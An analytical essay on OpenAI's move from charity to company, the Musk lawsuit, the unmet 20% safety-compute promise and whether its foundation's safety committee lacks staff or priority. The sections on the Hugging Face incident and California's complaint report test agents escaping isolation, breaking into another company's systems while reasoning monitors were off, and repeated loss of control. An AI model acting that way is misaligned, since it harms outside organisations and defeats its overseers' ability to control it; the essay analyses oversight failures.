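OpenAI began in 2015 as a charity, and in 2019 it created a company that could take money from investors. Its leaders say that donors would never have given enough. That is probably true of the billions they wanted, but they wanted billions because they had decided to compete with Google to build the most advanced AI.

### What OpenAI promised

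At its launch, OpenAI (2015) said that as a non-profit it would be "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". It would strongly encourage its researchers to publish and would share any patents with the world. Its co-chairs were Sam Altman, now its chief executive, and Elon Musk, who runs the car maker Tesla. They and several other funders had committed $1 billion, and OpenAI expected to spend only a tiny fraction of it in the next few years.

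When OpenAI applied to the IRS for tax-exempt status in 2016, it said it did not plan to enter joint ventures with for-profit organisations or help develop commercial products. It also said it would regularly release its research and share its software under open-source licences, according to ABC News' *Documents show OpenAI's long journey from nonprofit to $157B valued company*.

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI said that its main duty was to humanity. It promised to stop competing with any safety-conscious project that came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) first, and to start helping it. It defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI also said that it would need "substantial resources" and expected to publish less of its research because of safety and security concerns.

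None of these documents contains a promise to remain a non-profit forever. *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that OpenAI argued in court that it never made one. "We are a non-profit" is a description, though a donor could reasonably have expected it to stay true. The 2016 statements about joint ventures and products were plans. Andrew Steinberg, a lawyer who advises non-profits, told ABC News that an organisation may change such plans if it reports the change on its tax returns, as OpenAI did.

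In November 2017 Greg Brockman, another co-founder, wrote in his private notes that he and his colleagues could not say they were committed to the non-profit. If they set up a for-profit three months later, he wrote, "then it was a lie". OpenAI published the notes in *The truth Elon left out* (2026).

The promises about openness were firmer, and a lack of money poorly explains why OpenAI published less, because publishing costs little. OpenAI's stated reason was safety. *OpenAI and Elon Musk* (OpenAI, 2024) reports that Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research director, told Musk it would be fine not to share the science as AI came closer, and that Musk replied "Yup". But OpenAI had told the IRS and the public that it would be more open than this. Willison found that in 2018 it dropped a sentence about openly sharing its plans and capabilities from the mission statement in its tax return.

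The wording of OpenAI's 2015 announcement has changed. Conn (2015) published a copy the same day in *OpenAI Announced*, which says that AI should be distributed as broadly and evenly "as is possible safely". OpenAI's own page now omits the word "safely". The original wording helps OpenAI, since it shows that the founders had set a limit on openness from the start.

### What donors gave

ProPublica's *Openai Inc* collects figures from the non-profit's tax returns. The table gives them in millions of dollars.

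| Year | Donations | Spending | Net assets at year end |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2016 | 13.8 | 11.2 | 2.6 |
| 2017 | 33.2 | 28.7 | 7.1 |
| 2018 | 49.9 | 51.5 | 2.2 |
| 2019 | 33.6 | 3.3 | 30.8 |

The non-profit's spending fell in 2019 because most of its staff had moved to the new company. Over the four years, donors gave $130.5 million, or 13% of the $1 billion announced.

Musk had suggested the $1 billion figure. Altman and Brockman had planned to raise $100 million, but Musk wanted a bigger number "to avoid sounding hopeless" and offered to cover whatever others didn't give, according to emails that OpenAI published. Donors gave more than Altman and Brockman had first planned to raise, but far less than OpenAI had announced.

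In 2023 Musk wrote that he had given $100 million. Questioned in court in 2026, he said, "In strict monetary terms, I contributed $38 million", according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* (2026). That is 29% of the total. He said he had held back because he was losing trust in the other founders. Musk could have afforded more, so the shortfall reflected his priorities, whether or not his reasons were good.

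Altman testified that when Musk stopped his quarterly gifts of $5 million, OpenAI had very little time before its money ran out. Altman and Brockman then raised about $50 million from charitable donors, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). The tax returns are consistent with this account, and show that donations rose by half in 2018, the first full year without Musk's gifts.

### What the founders thought they needed

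In 2017 OpenAI's software beat top human players at Dota 2, a video game. The founders concluded that further progress depended on much more computing power. OpenAI (2024) published emails from this period in *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit*. In July 2017 Sutskever wrote that OpenAI should go from 600 graphics chips to 5,000, which would cost at most $18 million over the next year. He thought AGI could ultimately be built with less than $10 billion of hardware. In November Brockman estimated that OpenAI would need at most $150 million for 2018, and added that "right now more dollars wouldn't make us move faster".

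| Goal | Cost | Years of donations at the 2018 rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The research OpenAI did in 2018 | $51.5 million | 1 |
| Brockman's upper limit for 2018 | $150 million | 3 |
| Sutskever's upper limit for AGI hardware | $10 billion | 200 |

Whether OpenAI lacked money depends on which of these goals is used to calculate *k*, the cost of carrying out its commitments. Donors could just about pay for the research it was already doing. If the full $1 billion had arrived, it would have paid for 19 years of research at the 2018 rate, but only a tenth of Sutskever's hardware.

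In December 2018 Altman told Musk that OpenAI should have enough money for about two years, "even with aggressive growth". OpenAI's tax return for that year lists total assets of $25.9 million, which would have lasted only six months at the 2018 rate of spending. Altman was presumably counting on donations or investments that hadn't yet arrived. If he was right about them, OpenAI wasn't in immediate financial trouble three months before it announced the for-profit company, though its leaders were worried about paying for much larger plans.

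### A company with capped returns

In March 2019 OpenAI announced a for-profit company, OpenAI LP, saying it had "decided to scale much faster than we'd planned" and would have to invest billions of dollars in computers and staff (OpenAI, 2019). Investors and employees could earn a limited return, and anything above the limit would belong to the non-profit. The limit for the first investors was 100 times what they had put in, so someone who invested $10 million would reach it only after earning $1 billion. TechCrunch pointed out that some people therefore thought the returns were "limited" in name only.

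In 2019 OpenAI kept its non-profit but moved most of its work into a new company whose investors had the first claim on any profits. The non-profit's board controlled the company. Only a minority of board members could hold a financial stake in it, and those who did could not vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission. The 2025 restructuring replaced this arrangement with a public benefit corporation.

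Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019 and, according to Altman's testimony, $13 billion in all. That total is about 100 times what donors gave in four years.

### Could a charity have raised the money?

Later in 2019 Altman said that OpenAI would "need more capital than any non-profit has ever raised, probably". Vanian (2019) noted in reply that the charity United Way said it raised $4.6 billion every year. At the trial Steven Molo, Musk's lawyer, reminded Altman that Stanford University had raised $3 billion. Altman answered that he did not believe he could have raised $200 billion for a non-profit through philanthropy.

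Neither side's comparison is very good. United Way and Stanford had been collecting donations for generations, whereas OpenAI had about 100 employees and an unproven idea. Altman's $200 billion is what the non-profit's stake in the company is worth today, which is more than OpenAI needed to raise to begin. A fairer test is whether donors would have given about $10 billion over several years.

Donations probably wouldn't have been enough. They would have had to grow enormously from $50 million a year, and Musk, who knew many rich people, thought raising that much was hopeless. Brockman recorded him as saying that when donors saw the $10 billion figure, "they're going to run to the hills". In January 2018 Brockman told Musk that people he had spoken to were interested in donating but had a "very large appetite" for investing. An investor who thought OpenAI had a 5% chance of paying out 100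 times the investment had a good financial reason to take the risk, while a donor would get no money back even if OpenAI succeeded.

OpenAI can also point to the staff it was losing. Brockman wrote that it lost them to other employers "pretty much only on comp" (pay), and a charity could not offer them shares.

OpenAI did not spend long trying to fund its larger plan through donations. It began raising money for the plan in late 2017 and announced its for-profit company in early 2019. In *Could anything but profit steer AI?* (O'Brien, 2026), Karan Girotra, a professor at Cornell Tech, says that big things can be built with non-profit money alone, although the uncertainty around AI in those years made it a risky investment. The best evidence that OpenAI tried to raise billions from donors would be a list of those it asked and their answers, which it has not published.

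### Other explanations

#### The goal was a choice

OpenAI's legal purpose was to make sure that AGI benefits humanity, and building it was only one way to do that. *An Open Letter*, from the campaign Not For Private Gain, makes this argument and quotes Brockman: "The true mission isn’t for OpenAI to build AGI." In its Charter, OpenAI also said that it would consider its mission fulfilled if it helped others to achieve that benefit. A charity with $50 million a year, which would have been large by the standards of today's AI non-profits, could have studied safety, tested other companies' models and published its results.

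OpenAI considered doing only policy and safety advocacy and rejected the idea. Its Charter says that advocacy alone would not be enough and that OpenAI had to be "on the cutting edge" of AI. This may have been right, because in 2018 few people would have listened to warnings about AGI from an organisation that couldn't build anything impressive.

The wish to compete also came before the shortage of money. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* includes an email from May 2015, months before OpenAI existed, in which Altman told Musk that if AI was coming anyway, it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". So OpenAI's leaders did not invent an expensive goal in 2019 to excuse a change they wanted for other reasons. But they chose that goal, so they could not blame its costs entirely on circumstances.

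#### Other structures were available

In court, Altman called a for-profit structure the only way to raise the money, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). The founders had considered several alternatives: selling a digital currency to raise $10 billion, merging with a hardware start-up, joining Tesla, and eventually becoming a government project. Most of these plans also involved a for-profit business, so they support the view that donations would not be enough. They don't show that OpenAI had to offer investors 100 times their money or move most of its staff out of the non-profit.

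Musk did not insist on a pure non-profit either. In November 2015 he suggested that an ordinary company with a parallel non-profit would probably be better. In September 2017 he had a public benefit corporation registered for OpenAI, and he wanted majority ownership and initial control of it. When Brockman and Sutskever objected to giving him that much power, he told them either to leave or to continue with OpenAI as a non-profit. He testified that he had never opposed for-profit AI companies, only turning a charity into one.

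This makes Musk a less credible defender of the non-profit form. It also supports OpenAI's claim that donations would not pay for AGI, since Musk, who had given the most money and badly wanted control, believed the same.

#### The founders stood to gain

Brockman testified that his stake in OpenAI was worth about $30 billion, and Sutskever put his at about $7 billion. Altman says he has no direct stake, though he has an indirect one through Y Combinator, a firm that invests in start-ups.

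These sums are weak evidence of what anyone wanted in 2019. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, testified that most people at his company were very sceptical of OpenAI's claims at the time. Few people could therefore have counted on such wealth. Sutskever had turned down $6 million a year at Google to join OpenAI, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* (2026).

The founders' words from 2017 are better evidence. In September Brockman and Sutskever told Musk and Altman that they had made a mistake by letting "the idea of financial return 2–3 years down the line" influence their decisions. In November Brockman wrote in his notes that "we truly want the b-corp", meaning a public benefit corporation. He ranked a public benefit corporation with suitable controls first, a well-funded non-profit second, and quitting to start something new third. According to the same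 notes, Sutskever said he could be happy in a non-profit.

The ranking suggests that at least Brockman would have preferred a company even if donors had been generous, but that enough donations might have kept him in a non-profit. The need for money and the preference for a company both favoured leaving the non-profit form, so the notes can't show whether either alone would have been enough.

Both sides chose which documents to publicise. Musk's lawyers quoted Brockman's phrase "pretty morally bankrupt", which in the full note described taking the non-profit from Musk and converting it without him. The remark is evidence of how Brockman thought he should treat Musk, but it does not show that he thought any for-profit would be wrong. OpenAI published more of the context, but still only the parts it selected.

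### Musk v. Altman

Musk sued OpenAI, Altman and Brockman in federal court in August 2024 for breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment. He alleged that they had used money given to a charity to build a business that made them rich, and that Microsoft had helped them. He asked for up to $134 billion in damages, the removal of Altman and Brockman, and the reversal of OpenAI's conversion to a for-profit.

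On 18 May 2026, after a three-week trial in Oakland, California, the jury decided in less than two hours that Musk had sued too late. The nine jurors stopped at the first question on the verdict form, according to Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026). The verdict was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it and dismissed the claims, including the one against Microsoft.

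Musk had three years to bring the claim for breach of charitable trust. OpenAI argued that this period had expired long ago because his direct donations stopped in 2017 and the for-profit company dated from 2019. Musk argued that the breach was not complete, or that he didn't know of it, until 2023, when, he said, a $10 billion investment from Microsoft led OpenAI to remove the limits on investors' returns. Earlier in the case, the judge had twice refused to settle this dispute herself because it depended on facts for a jury to weigh.

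William Savitt, OpenAI's lead lawyer, called the verdict substantive, and it was a real finding that Musk had acted too late. But the court did not decide whether a charitable trust existed, whether anyone had breached it, or whether OpenAI could have survived on donations. A claim can be too late whether or not it is true, so the verdict isn't evidence for either side on whether OpenAI lacked money.

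Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States (The Decoder, 2026). The judge suggested that an appeal would be difficult and said there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for the jury's finding (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*). There appears to have been no ruling on an appeal by early December 2026.

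### What happened when the money arrived

Once OpenAI had billions of dollars, it developed commercial products and still kept much of its research private. If it had set aside its early plans only because it lacked money, it might have returned to some of them at that point. OpenAI says it now serves its mission by making its tools widely available, and hundreds of millions of people use a free version. This benefits the public, but it is different from the open research OpenAI described to the IRS.

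This test is hard to apply because the money came from investors. A donor's gift might have let OpenAI go back to publishing everything, but Microsoft expected a return. OpenAI also needed far more money by then because each new model required more computing power than the last.

#### The 20% promise

A later promise is easier to judge. In July 2023 OpenAI set up a Superalignment team to work out how to control AI systems that might threaten humanity. It promised that, over the next four years, the team would get 20% of the computing power OpenAI had already secured.

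In May 2024, Kahn (2024) reported in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* that the team never received the promised computing power, citing people familiar with the team's work. According to Quartz's summary of the report, OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips, and its share never came close to 20%. Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led the team, had just resigned, and OpenAI had folded the team into its wider research, according to Goldman and Kahn (2024). OpenAI did not immediately respond to Quartz's request for comment, and it doesn't seem to have published figures to confirm or refute the report.

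A later New Yorker investigation put the team's share at 1% to 2%, according to daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here’s what OpenAI actually spent*. If that figure is right and refers to the same total, the team received between a twentieth and a tenth of what OpenAI had promised.

OpenAI could defend itself by pointing to the wording of the promise, which covered only the computing power it had secured by July 2023. The promised amount therefore became a smaller share of the total as OpenAI bought more. If the total had doubled by May 2024, the team would have been due 10% of it, which is still at least five times the reported share. OpenAI could also say that it had until 2027 to provide the full amount, but it broke up the team after ten of the 48 months, and Kahn's sources described refused requests rather than a schedule for later delivery.

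A lack of capacity doesn't convincingly explain the shortfall, because OpenAI had promised a share of chips it already had. It may have needed them to serve ChatGPT's customers or train its next model, but its leaders knew about those needs in July 2023 or could have foreseen most of them. Either they overpromised with the 20%, because they had already promised the chips to others, or they gave other work priority. The second explanation fits the reported refusals better, though those reports rely largely on anonymous sources.

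The episode therefore suggests that by 2023 OpenAI's leaders often put other uses of computing power ahead of a public safety promise they could have kept. It can't show what the founders wanted in 2019, because the promise concerned one team's chips, not whether OpenAI should be a charity. By then OpenAI had also gained investors, customers and strong competitors, any of which could have changed its priorities. The 2019 decision may even have helped cause the later decision to use the chips for other things, since a company that has taken billions from investors has to earn money with its chips.

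Some of the people involved cared about both safety and money. Sutskever pressed for far more spending on computers in 2017 and supported creating a for-profit. He later led the team that was refused the chips, and he testified in 2026 that the team had been doing OpenAI's most important work for the long term, according to Askhoma's *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster*.

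## Is the OpenAI Foundation's oversight short of resources or of priority?

The OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI, owns shares worth close to $200 billion, yet it may have nobody working full-time on overseeing the company's safety decisions, which is one of its main jobs. A lack of money can't explain that, but a lack of time, experts or information might, as might a decision to put other work first. The public record points mostly to other work taking priority, though OpenAI has published so little about the foundation's staff that outsiders can't be sure there is a gap.

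### What OpenAI agreed to

OpenAI could not easily have restructured in October 2025 if the attorneys general of California and Delaware had objected. Both agreed not to object in return for a list of undertakings from OpenAI. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) contains the undertakings for California, and the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) announced a parallel statement.

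The foundation controls the company through a separate class of shares that lets its board appoint and remove the company's directors, so its control doesn't depend on how much of the company it owns. When the restructuring closed, it held 26% of the company, worth about $130 billion. In March 2026 the company raised $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion. If all of that money bought new shares, the foundation's holding fell to 22.3% but rose in value to about $190 billion, according to Not For Private Gain (2026).

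The foundation board's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) can make the company reduce a risk, and can halt the release of a model even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. The company also had to sign a contract giving the committee "an effective approval right" over its actions on safety and security. On these matters, the company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' profits. The committee oversees the development of models as well as their release. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, said its responsibilities include both chatbots that damage people's mental health and threats to humanity's survival (Fortune (2025)).

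Under paragraph 13 of the memorandum, the company must provide, without charge, any staff or other resources the foundation reasonably needs to support its mission. These can include the company's research, AI models, operational support and employees. If the two sides disagree about what is reasonable, the foundation's board decides. The company can't end this arrangement without the foundation's written consent.

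The foundation could therefore get people to help the SSC without paying or recruiting anyone. Harbour Commons had to find $180,000 for its test, but for the OpenAI Foundation the cost of borrowing an engineer, *k*, is close to zero.

However, the paragraph doesn't mention the SSC and doesn't oblige the foundation to ask for anything. If the foundation never requests staff, the company breaks no promise by not sending any. Having no oversight staff would then be an implementation gap only if it stopped the committee from overseeing and reviewing the company's safety practices, which the memorandum says the committee will do.

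### What the critics found

The campaign Not For Private Gain reviewed the agreements in September 2026. It found no public evidence that the foundation had any staff dedicated to overseeing the company, and pointed out that the SSC consisted entirely of part-time board members. The foundation had no chief executive. It had made its first full-time hires in March 2026, nearly five months after the restructuring.

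That month the foundation said it expected to invest at least $1 billion over the next year, including early spending towards a previous commitment of $25 billion (OpenAI). The $1 billion is about 0.5% of the foundation's wealth. Not For Private Gain compared this with the 5%, or about $10 billion, that a private foundation would have to pay out. Twenty full-time overseers at $579,000 each, the top of the range METR advertised for a security engineer, would cost $11.6 million a year, or just over 1% of the planned $1 billion. Even at $3 million each, they would cost 6% of it.

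Not For Private Gain also rated OpenAI on 20 undertakings:

| Rating in September 2026 | Undertakings |
| --- | --- |
| Compliant | 5 |
| Presumed compliant | 8 |
| Partially compliant | 1 |
| Potentially non-compliant | 3 |
| Uncertain, or deadline not yet reached | 3 |

Paragraph 13 was one of the three provisions rated as potential failures. The others were the duty to consider only the mission on safety matters and the requirement that most of the company's directors be independent. None of the ratings was a definite finding of a breach.

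The *OpenAI Report Card*, which appeared around the agreements' first anniversary, was harsher. It judged that OpenAI had met the minimum requirements for non-profit control "but not the intent". It misstated paragraph 13, however, by saying that the foundation had to staff and resource the SSC properly. That duty falls on the company and depends on what the foundation reasonably needs. The report card also said that OpenAI had dissolved its Preparedness team, which assessed the most serious risks from new models, but OpenAI says the team still exists, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI preparedness team*.

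Both reviews come from OpenAI's critics. Not For Private Gain called the restructuring "a major loss for the public", and five people from two advocacy groups, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology and Encode AI, wrote its review. They could see only public information, so the foundation may have oversight staff it has never mentioned. But they gave OpenAI credit on many points. The group had also named staffing as a key indicator before the review, in its November 2025 update, and warned there that public advocates would "take notice" if OpenAI fell short (Not For Private Gain).

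### Evidence that the committee has used its powers

Kolter testified at the *Musk v. Altman* trial in May 2026 that "there were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". He said the SSC had caused other delays by asking for more information before its final review, and that nobody had pushed back.

This is the best evidence that oversight works, since Kolter gave it under oath and it describes decisions that slowed the company down. OpenAI hasn't said which models the SSC delayed, for how long or why. The lack of resistance could mean that the company respects the committee, or that the committee has asked only for delays the company could easily accept.

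Bret Taylor, who chairs the boards of both the foundation and the company, was less reassuring at the same trial. Asked whether the non-profit had staff dedicated to AI safety research, he indicated that it didn't. He said the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety", while the foundation was a "grantmaking organization". Not For Private Gain took this as a sign that OpenAI's leaders had lost sight of the foundation's oversight role.

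That may read too much into an answer about research, which the company is better placed to do. But the foundation presents itself similarly on its home page, which describes three "priority programs", on life sciences, AI resilience and civil society, that all involve grants or outside projects. OpenAI's first restructuring plan, in December 2024, would have made the non-profit a separate philanthropic body with no explicit role in AI safety. Taylor's description would have suited that plan, but the attorneys general approved a different arrangement.

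#### Paul Christiano's appointment

On 9 September 2026 the foundation appointed Paul Christiano to its board and to the SSC. Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, then founded the non-profit Alignment Research Center and evaluated advanced models for the US government. He is a non-voting observer on the company's board. His appointment met the requirement for a second director who sits only on the foundation's board, about six weeks before the deadline.

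The *OpenAI Report Card* suggested that Christiano's appointment was a public relations move, because it came during the uproar over the Hugging Face incident. Scrutiny may well have hastened it, but the SSC still gained someone who can question the company's engineers on technical details. He is also unlikely to play down the danger. In his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he estimated a 15% risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI within three years, and wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to make the risk acceptable.

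But Christiano can't fill the staffing gap alone, because he is another part-time member. The OpenAI Foundation announced that he would keep his government post and, in that job, withdraw from all matters involving OpenAI and all model evaluations. He has written that the world should judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results", and by that standard the committee's next actions matter more than his appointment.

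### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from an environment meant to isolate them and broke into Hugging Face's systems. About 700 agents took part in the attack, which lasted roughly two and a half days. OpenAI took about a week to realise that its own models were responsible.

According to Not For Private Gain's account, OpenAI's staff linked suspicious activity to its hacking tests on 27 June but advised that stopping the tests "was not required". On 4 July the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI patched it and resumed the tests three days later. The monitors that check models' written reasoning were not running on these tests.

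Each of these decisions concerned safety during a model's development, so it fell within the SSC's remit. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the committee heard about any of them before the attack. OpenAI said afterwards that the SSC would oversee its investigation.

The incident suggests a limit to what Kolter's two delays can show. Before a release, the company has to bring a finished model to the committee, and a few part-time directors can ask questions and refuse to approve it. No similar process alerts them to a strange message on a test server in June. They would need either staff who follow the tests or a rule that requires engineers to report certain events.

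Even with ample staff, the foundation might have missed the problem, since OpenAI's own engineers misjudged it. Models from Anthropic and Meta also gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems, so the attack alone is weak evidence that the foundation neglected its duties.

#### California's complaint

On 16 November 2026 Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, sued the OpenAI Foundation and the company. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous "without proper oversight" and in a flawed environment. Bonta argues that OpenAI assured the public it supervised these tests constantly, but broke its own policies and ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped. He blames a culture that puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety.

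OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Bonta also accuses OpenAI of stonewalling his investigation by answering subpoenas mostly with public material and redacted messages. He is seeking fines, any profits from the alleged violations, and court orders to change how OpenAI operates.

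No court has yet tested these allegations. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the suit singled out one company over a problem that every major AI lab had identified. He said OpenAI had since published detailed technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

The complaint refers to the foundation and the company together as "OpenAI", so its general allegations about oversight don't show which of them failed. The distinction matters because the remedy for engineers not monitoring their agents differs from the remedy for directors not supervising the engineers. Bonta sued under California's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, so he can win without proving that anyone broke the restructuring agreements. He also has a stake in the question, because he said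 the concessions he obtained ensured "safety will be prioritized" (the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025)).

### What else could be scarce?

#### Time

The OpenAI Foundation's programmes are new, which is a reasonable explanation for its slow start on grants. Hiring takes months, and in August 2026 the foundation described its team as "still small" and advertised more than 20 roles.

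It explains the lack of oversight staff less well. OpenAI's board formed the SSC in May 2024 (OpenAI, 2024), more than two years before the attack on Hugging Face. Since the restructuring, the foundation has also been able to borrow people from the company, and doing so should take weeks rather than months.

The order in which the foundation hired also matters. The August announcement named five posts: heads of Alzheimer's work, grant operations and talent, and chiefs of staff for two grant programmes. None was for overseeing the company, though the roles it did not name might have included one. The OpenAI Foundation's *Open roles* also listed a post to arrange access to the company's models and computing power for the foundation's AI resilience programme. The foundation therefore planned to use the company's resources for its grantmaking, and could have sought help for the SSC in the same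 way.

#### Experts

Few people can judge whether a test environment will keep a model that is good at hacking from escaping, and most of them already work for AI companies or their evaluators. If the foundation had advertised for such people and failed to hire them, the shortage would be a strong excuse. Christiano's appointment is the only public sign that it tried.

An engineer on loan from the company to the SSC might have to criticise the manager who will decide her next promotion, and paragraph 13 doesn't solve this problem. The foundation could reduce it by hiring her permanently or by paying an outside group.

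Outside experts were willing to work with OpenAI. METR and Redwood Research investigated the Hugging Face incident, and in November the company began a pilot in which Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce assess its models, safeguards and monitoring on site (OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*). But according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the pilot's access seemed much more restricted than the "employee level" access Altman had promised. These groups would add to the SSC's capacity only if they could report to it directly.

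#### Information

On paper, the SSC has good access to information. Its chair can attend all meetings of the company's board and board committees, and receives the board's regular materials and any additional ones on safety and security. But the chair won't learn of a problem this way if the company's engineers never tell the board about it. With its own staff, the SSC could examine test records and incident reports without waiting for a manager to pass them on.

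The committee also depends on employees being willing to speak up. In October 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers, two of whom had worked on the Hugging Face investigation. The three wrote to the SSC and two other bodies that the firings had made former colleagues afraid to speak openly (Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*). OpenAI told the Associated Press that it had fired them for a breach of trust, not for raising safety concerns. The researchers have an obvious interest in their version, but if they are even partly right, the SSC now needs its own staff more than before.

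A lack of information may well have weakened the SSC's oversight, but it is a weaker excuse for the foundation, which can remove the company's directors and demand the company's help. The company was mainly at fault if it withheld incident reports that the SSC had asked for, but the foundation was mainly at fault if the SSC didn't ask for them.

#### Independent directors

The foundation has 11 directors, and nine also sit on the company's board. In July 2026, the foundation added David Vélez and Robin Vince to both boards. Each runs a business that is an OpenAI customer. According to Not For Private Gain, six of the ten directors before Christiano joined had commercial ties to OpenAI or its market.

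The overlap weakens paragraph 13 in particular. If the company refused to lend the SSC ten engineers, the foundation's board could overrule it, but nine of the people voting would also be company directors. They might prevent the disagreement from ever reaching a vote.

One advantage of overlap is that directors who sit on both boards know more about the company than outsiders would. The agreements also require them to consider only the mission on safety matters, in both roles. The effect of that requirement depends largely on what counts as a safety matter, and OpenAI hasn't published its definition. A decision to resume testing three days after agents crashed a server should count, but a manager could treat it as a scheduling question.

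The foundation could have appointed more independent directors at any time, since its board chooses the company's directors. It waited until September 2026 to appoint a second, and stopped at the number the agreements required.

### Which explanation fits best?

The public record fits a lack of priority better than a lack of resources. The foundation apparently built up its grantmaking first and left oversight to part-time directors who relied on the company for staff and information. The foundation had the money to do both, and the company had to lend it staff on request. Under the definitions used for smaller non-profits, any resulting gap would be a value failure, even if the directors sincerely believed that curing diseases was more urgent or that the company's own safety teams were enough.

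Some of the six tests from the study of treaties and human rights support this view. The foundation doesn't appear to have said publicly that it lacked oversight staff or asked anyone to help find them, though it called its team small when recruiting for other work. Its stake grew by roughly $60 billion in the five months after the restructuring, and it isn't known to have added oversight staff. This growth is weaker evidence than it seems, because the SSC never lacked money.

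OpenAI has a mixed record on promises that need few resources to keep. It kept its headquarters in California, left its Charter online and appointed the second director early. But it also agreed to publish a report on its progress towards the mission at least once a year, and it does not appear to have published one by early December 2026. The memorandum sets no exact date for the first report, but the restructuring's anniversary passed in October. A lack of staff can't explain the missing report at a company of OpenAI's size, although its lawyers may have urged caution with a lawsuit under way.

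OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its main policy for deciding when a model is safe to release, is another case where oversight needed few resources. OpenAI committed to reviewing the framework at least once a year. In September 2026 the latest version was 17 months old and still didn't mention that the SSC belonged to the foundation or could halt a release. OpenAI may have reviewed the framework and left it unchanged, and in August it said it would update it. Still, a committee paying close attention could have asked for those corrections in an afternoon.

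Comparing the foundation with similar organisations helps little, because hardly any other non-profit controls a company like OpenAI. The foundation also hasn't published what it spends on oversight, so nobody can calculate that spending as a share of its funds.

Kolter's testimony and Christiano's appointment are evidence that the foundation's leaders take safety seriously when a model is about to be released or when the public is watching. They are much weaker evidence of how seriously its leaders take safety in the ordinary weeks in between, which is when the agents escaped.

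### What would settle the question?

The main evidence of whether the SSC lacked staff, and why, is what the foundation asked for and how the company answered. OpenAI should have records of both.

| What the records might show | What it would mean |
| --- | --- |
| The SSC asked for staff and has them | No staffing gap, only poor disclosure |
| Nobody asked | A question of priorities, unless the directors had good reason to think they needed no help |
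| The company refused and the foundation's board gave way | Priorities again, probably made worse by the overlapping boards |
| The board insisted and the company still refused | The foundation lacked the power to enforce its rights, and the company broke paragraph 13 |
| The foundation tried to recruit overseers and failed | A shortage of experts |

OpenAI could answer most of this on one page of its annual report by stating how many people support the SSC, how many hours they work, who employs them, and how often the company has refused a request for help. Publishing this information would not help hackers or competitors. Not For Private Gain asked for specific numbers of this kind so that outsiders could track them from year to year.

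A second page could give the date the SSC first heard about the escaped agents and describe what it did next. If it knew in June and let the tests continue, more staff might not have changed anything. If it learned in mid-July along with everyone else, someone needs to explain why the warnings never reached it. OpenAI could also publish its contract with the SSC and a short account of the two delays, leaving out technical details.

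The attorneys general can ask the question about staff directly, without waiting for publication. Under the memorandum, members of one of the foundation's board committees must be available to meet California's officials twice a year, and senior people from the company must be available every quarter. If OpenAI doesn't answer, the lawsuit may force it to hand over the documents, though a settlement could keep them private.
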